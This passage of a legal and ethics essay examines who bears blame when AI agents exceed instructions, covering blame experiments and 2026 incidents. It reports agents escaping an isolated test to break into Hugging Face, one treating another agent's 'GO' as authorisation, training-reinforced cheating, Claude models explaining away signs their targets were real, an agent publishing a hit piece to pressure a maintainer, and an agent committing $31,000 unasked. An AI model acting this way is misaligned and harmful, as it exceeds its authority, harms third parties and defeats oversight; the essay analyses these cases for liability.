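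In the first study, 50 people read this story and gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the user left for the AI system to decide. A later study, also with about 160 people, kept the user's instruction the same but described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out.

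| What the story said | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user told it to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| It chose both the goal, which was to gain influence, and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The user told it to make money, and its two components did the hacking | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool) |

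People seem to care most about whether the user asked for the harm. The user's blame falls from 87 in the first story to 50 in the second, where the user left the means open and did not ask for a crime. The third story helps separate these two explanations. The AI system has discretion over the goal as well as the means, yet the user's blame is almost the same as in the second story, so the extra discretion made little difference.

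This is a sensible way to judge the owner of the heaters. An owner who never asked for a lie deserves less blame than one who ordered it, but the agent's freedom to decide when to hold the sale doesn't reduce the owner's blame any further.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. An AI system told a human to make money, and the human chose to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the human's blame at about 94, twenty points higher than the AI system's when it made the same choice. They rated the AI system's blame for its instruction at about 25, half the human user's rating for the same instruction. People apparently hold humans to a higher standard in both roles.

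No version of the study had a human instructing another human, so it can't show whether a user escapes more blame by using an AI agent than by using an employee. "Hiding Behind Machines" (2022), a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, suggests that a user does, since it found that principals avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. Furlough and colleagues had earlier found that people blame a robot more if they are told it is autonomous.

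Cars that share control with their drivers are a partial exception. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when the driver and the car both make a mistake, people blame the car less than the driver. People may see a driver who is supposed to be watching the road more as a second driver who failed to brake than as a principal who delegated the driving.

Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to the story. In the version where the user asked only for money, the developer had skipped the safety tests that could have predicted the hacking, and the user had left the system unsupervised. Participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the AI system that did the hacking. Ratings of the AI system barely changed from the earlier study, but ratings of the user fell significantly. When the user had ordered the hacking, and the developer had found the danger in tests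 but released the system anyway, ratings of the user fell less and the user still got the most blame.

Participants blamed the AI system heavily and still held the developer responsible, which suggests that developers can't count on the public to blame the software instead. It is less clear whether participants would also hold a careful developer responsible, because the developer was at fault in both versions.

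### When a shift in blame is a mistake

These experiments describe how people assign blame, which can help predict how a jury or an angry customer will react. But common judgements can be mistaken. One sign of a mistake is that people assign blame differently when nothing relevant to blame has changed.

In the story with two components, for example, the user gives the same instruction with the same knowledge, and the bank customers lose their money in the same way, yet the user's blame drops from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale and were not asked to divide a fixed amount of blame, but they seem to have done so anyway. Gardner's objection to the displacement view, that a hired killer's guilt does not reduce that of the person who hired him, applies here too. It applies even more strongly to software, because a company can describe the same product as one component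 or as ten.

The effect of adding the developer is harder to call a mistake. People who learn that the developer skipped its safety tests also learn that the user relied on a product that should have been safer, which could be a fair reason to blame the user less.

The participants rated the AI system as better able to foresee the harm when it chose the hacking itself (69 out of 100) than when the user had ordered it to hack (52). These ratings are also suspicious, because a system ordered to hack bank accounts has at least as much warning that someone will lose money. Summers noted that some psychologists suspect people decide whom to blame first and then name a cause to match. People may judge foresight in the same way.

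Comparing cases side by side can also expose mistakes in how people assign blame. Oexl cites work by Paharia and colleagues in which people judged unethical acts more leniently when they were carried out through an intermediary, but only if they saw the cases one at a time. If the leniency disappears once people can compare the cases, they probably wouldn't defend it on reflection. Paharia and colleagues gave the example of the drug company Merck, which sold the rights to a cancer drug to a smaller firm called Ovation. Ovation then raised the price more than tenfold, and the public generally didn't hold Merck responsible. Oexl points out that a seller can charge so much for a drug that the buyer has little choice but to raise the price.

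Blaming the principal less when her delegate was powerless looks like a mistake for the same reason. In Santa Barbara, the principal who delegated made an unfair split certain, just as if she had chosen it herself. Her best excuse is that she didn't pick which recipient got nothing, but the recipients' deductions didn't depend on who that was. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) found that people also make the opposite mistake, blaming others who were not responsible for what happened.

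People shift blame away from a principal because the delegate had discretion, but this is only sometimes justified. It is right to blame the principal less if the delegate had a real chance to do the right thing and the principal had reason to trust the delegate, but not merely because someone else carried out the harm.

The experiments also have practical limits. A student who loses a few dollars in a game may react differently from a buyer who has lost $10,000, and Carro and Lagnado's evidence comes from variations on a single story about a crime. Jurors also have to listen to evidence and apply legal standards. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) comes closer to a jury's task by having mock jurors consider the user, the victim and the company that deployed the AI system. They first decide whether each party contributed to the harm, did so on purpose, should have prevented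 it and could have done so with reasonable effort. Asking these questions separately makes it easier to see whether people who excuse the user have a reason.

### Being vague on purpose

If vague instructions attract less blame, some principals will give them for that reason. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that sold a similar service, offering temporary executives to make unpopular decisions so that the permanent leaders could take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings". The consultancy was open about this purpose, whereas an owner who says "best price you can get, and I don't want to know how" may want to profit from a lie without having to ask for one.

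The Zurich experiment supports this worry, since delegation more than tripled once recipients could punish. But some principals delegated even when nobody could punish them, although they would have earned more on average by choosing the unfair split themselves. Perhaps they wanted to avoid feeling greedy. The participants who turned the dial towards profit had nobody to fear either, which suggests that vagueness helps people excuse themselves as well as avoid blame from others.

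Not everyone delegates to avoid blame. In the Santa Barbara version where the delegate chose the victim, 13 of the 40 principals chose an unfair split themselves, although delegating would have cost them less in deductions and could not have led to a fair split. Oexl suggests that passing a harmful act to someone else may feel wrong in itself.

Vague instructions are usually innocent, however, and leaving out "be honest" proves little by itself. The omission is more suspicious if the owner had a reason to think about honesty, for example because the agent had invented a warranty the week before. An owner who knew that and still didn't add a one-line ban on false claims about the goods has much less of an excuse, because such bans reduced cheating in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

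Telling a delegate "I don't want to know how" is worse than simply not specifying a method. Leaving the method to the delegate saves the owner time, but refusing to hear about it afterwards saves almost none and mainly lets the owner deny knowledge later. This doesn't prove that the owner wanted the delegate to lie, since some people say such things only because they are busy. But it does remove the usual excuse for leaving the method open, which is that the delegate knows the trade better.

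The law could make this problem worse by leaving juries to divide the fault. California's statute on AI harms lets defendants bring evidence about the fault of others, and an owner's lawyer would naturally dwell on the AI agent, its components and its developer. If jurors react like the participants in these experiments, the owner will seem less to blame with each culprit added. The buyer's lawyer could respond by asking the jury to compare this owner with one who had typed "lie if you have to", and to say what this owner did differently other than avoid those words.

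## What the views say about AI agents that exceeded their instructions

The heater sale is invented, but in 2026 several AI agents did things that nobody had asked them to do. Two worked for private users who had not built any of the models. In two other incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, so the developer was also the principal. Moving responsibility from the principal to the developer therefore changes nothing for the two companies, though it could make a large difference to the private users.

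### A sponsorship at Davos

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak, or at least have some meetings, at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept, the agent struck a deal with a Swiss businessman for a corporate sponsorship, at a price of 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao retells the story from a March 2026 *New York Times* report.

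In the heater sale a stranger lost money, but at Davos the principal, Heyneman, was most at risk. If the person who gives an instruction is responsible for the result, Heyneman owed the full price unless the agent lacked authority to promise it. Its actual authority is doubtful, since a sensible assistant wouldn't spend $31,000 on a speaking slot without checking. But conferences sell access through sponsorships, so the purchase was at least a recognisable way of doing what he had asked. Yao accepts that the usual language about the scope of an authorisation can "point both ways" here.

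Apparent authority would depend on what the businessman could reasonably believe, and on what Heyneman had done to make him believe it. An agent that writes from its user's email account appears to act for the user. But if the businessman knew he was negotiating with software, he had more reason to ask for a signature.

For Yao, responsibility depends on whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or a route the agent chose and never showed him. He never saw it, so on this approach more of the responsibility falls on the company that let its agent promise so much money without asking. This is more compatible with agency law than it seems. When a human broker exceeds his instructions but appears to have authority, the principal has to honour the deal and can then recover the loss from the broker. Heyneman could likewise owe the organisers and have a claim against the developer.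 If the developer's terms of service excluded such claims, he would bear the loss.

The 4,000 euros are a separate matter, because Heyneman decided to pay them when he was awake and knew the facts. The threat to bar him put some pressure on him, but hardly enough to make the payment somebody else's choice.

### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which then wrote and published an article attacking him. His account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. MJ Rathbun appears to be the agent that Weinstock classed as a fox because it had no accountable owner.

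The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment", denied commissioning or reading the article, and apologised. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents. According to a later post by Shambaugh, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

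Yao adds that the operator had let the agent look for bugs, submit code, respond to other programmers and write a blog, with very little prompting. Blogging about a rejected contribution falls within that work, much as pulling across the road fell within the bus driver's work in *Limpus*. The operator did not know about this article, but had decided to let the agent publish articles without anyone reading them first.

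Shambaugh might still struggle in court. In US defamation law, a private person usually has to prove that the defendant was at least careless about whether a damaging statement was true. Letting software publish unread articles about named people looks careless. But if a judge treated Shambaugh as a public figure, he would have to prove that the operator knew the article was false or had serious doubts about it, which is hard to prove about someone who hadn't read it. He would also have to find out who the operator is.

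The six days matter whatever one thinks of the original article. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is at fault for doing nothing after a subordinate's crime. An operator who knew what the agent had published and left it running failed in the same way.

Holding a developer responsible is harder here than in the heater sale, because the company whose model wrote the article may have handled only a small part of the agent's work and known nothing about the blog. A model that responds to a rejection with a personal attack still has a fault that its developer might have found in testing, and the operator's logs could show which model wrote the article. But most of the responsibility seems to lie with the operator, who chose the models, combined them and gave them somewhere to publish.

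### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had reduced refusals in the models being tested and left off the filters that restrain its commercial models, in order to measure the tested models' full capabilities.

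OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is accurate, because nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face, but it would not by itself be a defence under California's statute. OpenAI had told them to attack something, so Ferguson's remark that audit trails lead back to somebody's instruction fits this incident better than it fits the heaters.

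Also, the agents often couldn't carry out the instruction honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now thinks they lacked a safe way to stop. It also found that a training run had reinforced some elaborate forms of cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat in the test. An employer who rewards salesmen for cheating and then sets them impossible targets bears much of the responsibility for what they do next.

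OpenAI had some warning, because in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't appreciate what this meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many of its models in training, but not in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

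OpenAI's leaders probably should have known, by the standard Article 28 sets for military commanders. The civilian standard, which requires a superior to have consciously disregarded clear information, would be harder to meet because the warning seems not to have reached the right people in a form they understood. That excuses an individual manager more than it excuses the company, which had the information and was responsible for getting it to the people who needed it.

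Some of the agents' recorded reasoning looks like that of a delegate who knows the limits of the job. One agent noted that its task didn't cover attacking the real Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as authorisation. In agency law, a colleague without authority can't confer any, so a human employee who relied on such a message would have a poor excuse. Other agents refused to take part.

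The refusals suggest that OpenAI could have made refusals more common, though they might also seem to support the view that each agent chose freely. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A developer that can change the rate of harm by that much has considerable control over the means, even if it can't predict what any one agent will do.

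### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of test records that the review had missed. A much wider search later found no others as severe.

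In each test, Anthropic told Claude to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It didn't specify a method or say that any systems were off limits, and it told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment.

Anthropic deliberately left the means open to see what Claude would try, but it left the limits open by oversight. It thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the exercise. Adding that explanation would have taken very little effort. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task, whereas a salesman in that position could have phoned the shop.

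In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" believed that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation and attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the internet was real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

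The new interpretation came from experiments as well as a rereading of the records. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, with clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation. It stopped attacking only when that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the job. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model had originally stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

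If a shop's AI agent had behaved like this, the September findings would shift responsibility from whoever set up the agent towards whoever trained it. In Anthropic's case, they mostly shift it between departments of the same company. The exception is Irregular, which looks less responsible if the models would have continued despite strong signs that something was wrong.

Irregular is also the only party in these tests, other than the developers, that could be an independent contractor. Under the ordinary contractor rule, the victims would have to sue Irregular for a careless mistake in the environment it built. But Anthropic wrote the prompts, supplied models without their usual safeguards and, by its own account, could have checked the connections or watched the logs. It could therefore be liable for its own carelessness, and perhaps under the exception for dangerous work. Anthropic said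 it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it said this in the spirit of a review that blames nobody and was not admitting liability.

In another incident the tester and the developer were different parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's testing. This time the model was meant to have internet access. The Institute would be responsible under the view that whoever gives an instruction answers for how it is carried out, while the argument from control over the means also implicates Anthropic, whose model again ran without safeguards.

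### Where the verdicts differ

| View | Davos | Matplotlib | OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever gives the instruction answers | Heyneman | The operator | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Whoever controls the means answers | The company whose agent could promise money without asking | Mostly the operator, who assembled the agent | OpenAI and Anthropic, with Irregular for the test environment |
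| A delegate's free choice makes the act its own | Nobody, since software can't bear the blame | Nobody, for the same reason | Nobody, for the same reason |
| No one may be responsible | Possible, if the developer had tested the agent well | Unlikely, since the operator chose not to read the articles | Unlikely, given the missed warnings and skipped checks |
| Each party answers for its own part | Heyneman for any limit he should have set, the developer for the missing confirmation | The operator for lax supervision, a model's developer for its readiness to attack people | OpenAI and Anthropic for both training and supervision, Irregular for its share of the mistake |

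The views differ most on Davos, where the user and the developer can each say that the other should have prevented the purchase. They are largely consistent on the operator of the Matplotlib agent, who was both user and deployer.

Under the first two views, the same companies are responsible for what happened in their tests, but the reason still matters. If OpenAI is responsible because it gave the instruction, it is responsible however careful it was. If it is responsible for its own failures, Hugging Face has to show that OpenAI should have acted on the warnings or watched the test more closely. There is good evidence of both, which also makes these incidents poor examples of a responsibility gap. The argument for a gap assumes that the people involved were careful, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published lists of precautions they could have taken.

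### Hacking that nobody intended

It matters much more in criminal law that nobody directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who deliberately access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences don't require intent to cause damage, but they still require intent to gain access. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack test targets, which the staff were entitled to have them do, and built an isolated environment to contain the agents. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who said hacking a website isn't enough for a crime: "it's that you knowingly hack a website."

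Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a bank has the intention the crime requires, whatever method the agent uses. But if they told it only to make money and it broke into a bank, they normally lack that intention, because a person doesn't intend means that never crossed their mind. In that case, the agent's discretion releases the principal. A human delegate could go to prison instead, but software can't, so there may be no one guilty of the crime.

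An owner might not avoid responsibility by saying "I don't want to know how." US courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it. That could apply to someone who has good reason to think an agent is hacking and refuses to look at its logs.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that AI agents could do what would be a crime if a human did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, presented the Hugging Face attack as a concrete example of AI agents exposing gaps in the law (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). But he was more hopeful than Weil, as he also saw two existing routes to accountability in the civil courts: state tort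 law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

Weil is right about a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still couldn't have prevented the attack. Ohm's alternatives are more useful against a careless developer. Hugging Face could point to the missed warnings and the lack of monitoring, which is the kind of evidence negligence claims usually rely on. But its losses may be mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, and a court might treat these as purely financial and refuse the claim.

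Victims of hacking can already sue under the federal statute, but they have to prove a violation, which carries the same requirement of intent. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested a new right for consumers to sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. That right would help only if Congress also removed the need to prove that a person intended the attack. Ohm also suggested strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents. None of the four incidents is known to have injured anyone physically, so that rule would not have covered them.

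### Whether existing law is enough

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

The argument for relying on existing law has some merit. Agency law already addresses purchases that exceed the buyer's instructions, and defamation law has long dealt with careless publishers. Ohm told the senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations. If Congress wrote a statute in response to the July hacking, it might also fit next year's incidents badly.

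But existing law doesn't reliably produce the result Bessent describes. Under negligence law, creators are liable for what they build only if they were careless, and even then often not for financial losses. The hacking statute applies to them only if they meant to hack. Someone could agree with Bessent about who ought to pay and conclude that Congress has to change the law.

Lawsuits also depend on victims knowing that something has happened to them. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. They found out because Anthropic had searched its records. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the September hearing, describes Senator Ruben Gallego's concern that companies have no general duty to report rogue models. Yao notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical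 incidents, but a report to the state may not reach the company whose data an agent has copied.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and had enough standing to ask for a remedy directly. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for the details to be published. OpenAI published a technical report in August. A small firm whose password leaked in one of Anthropic's tests would have much less power to negotiate.

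As well as relying on lawsuits, the administration has told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force gave this instruction on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The group warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Stanciuc mentions no penalty, and the warning doesn't settle whether the developer or the business using the model has to take responsibility.

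### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed at least three ways to close the gap. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the hacking statute. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The newsletter Transformer covered the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

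| Proposal | Who would be liable | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators | They knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | They lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Their AI caused the harm, even if they took reasonable care |
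| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Their model took an unintended action against a third party |

葉 reports that the Hawley-Murphy bill would expose both operators and developers to criminal penalties as well as civil claims. Murphy said executives might even go to prison. By 葉's account, developers could be convicted if they should have known what their agent could do, which would make them easier to convict than operators. This difference is reasonable, since a developer can test an agent's hacking ability and most users can't. Before the bill's details appeared, Roll Call described Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design" and "reckless deployment". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so that version would have been more lenient toward developers.

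The separate standards would make little difference to OpenAI because it was both operator and developer, so prosecutors could use the easier test. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it, so the dispute would be about its safeguards. OpenAI could cite the isolated environment and the previously unknown software flaws that the agents used to get out, while prosecutors could cite the late-May warning and the missing monitoring.

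The standards would matter more for the UK Institute's test, if US law applied to it. The Institute would be liable as operator only if it had known what the agent would do, while a court would judge Anthropic by whether its safeguards were reasonable. But Anthropic had left the safeguards off so that the model could be tested. If a court counted this against Anthropic, developers would have a reason to refuse outside testers the access they need.

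Under Trahan's draft, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which would avoid most of the argument about monitoring. The economic case for such strict liability is strongest where a developer can influence how often harm occurs, and OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests that it can. Shambaugh might also benefit, because he could sue a developer without identifying the anonymous operator, but he would have to show which company's model wrote the article. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not help him, because the agent attacked his reputation, not his computer.

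The SAFE AI Act draft makes a developer liable for an attack because it was unintended, whereas the hacking statute doesn't hold the developer liable if nobody intended the attack. The draft would need to specify whose intention counts. If a user deliberately turns a model against a stranger, the user intended the attack but the developer didn't, and the developer could fairly object to paying for all the harm.

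In early October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced the Hawley-Murphy bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it. None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of models.

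Heyneman might be no better off even if Congress passed all three. An unwanted sponsorship isn't hacking, and as the agent's user he wasn't a third party. The organisers might count as a third party if they had turned away another sponsor because of the agent's promise.
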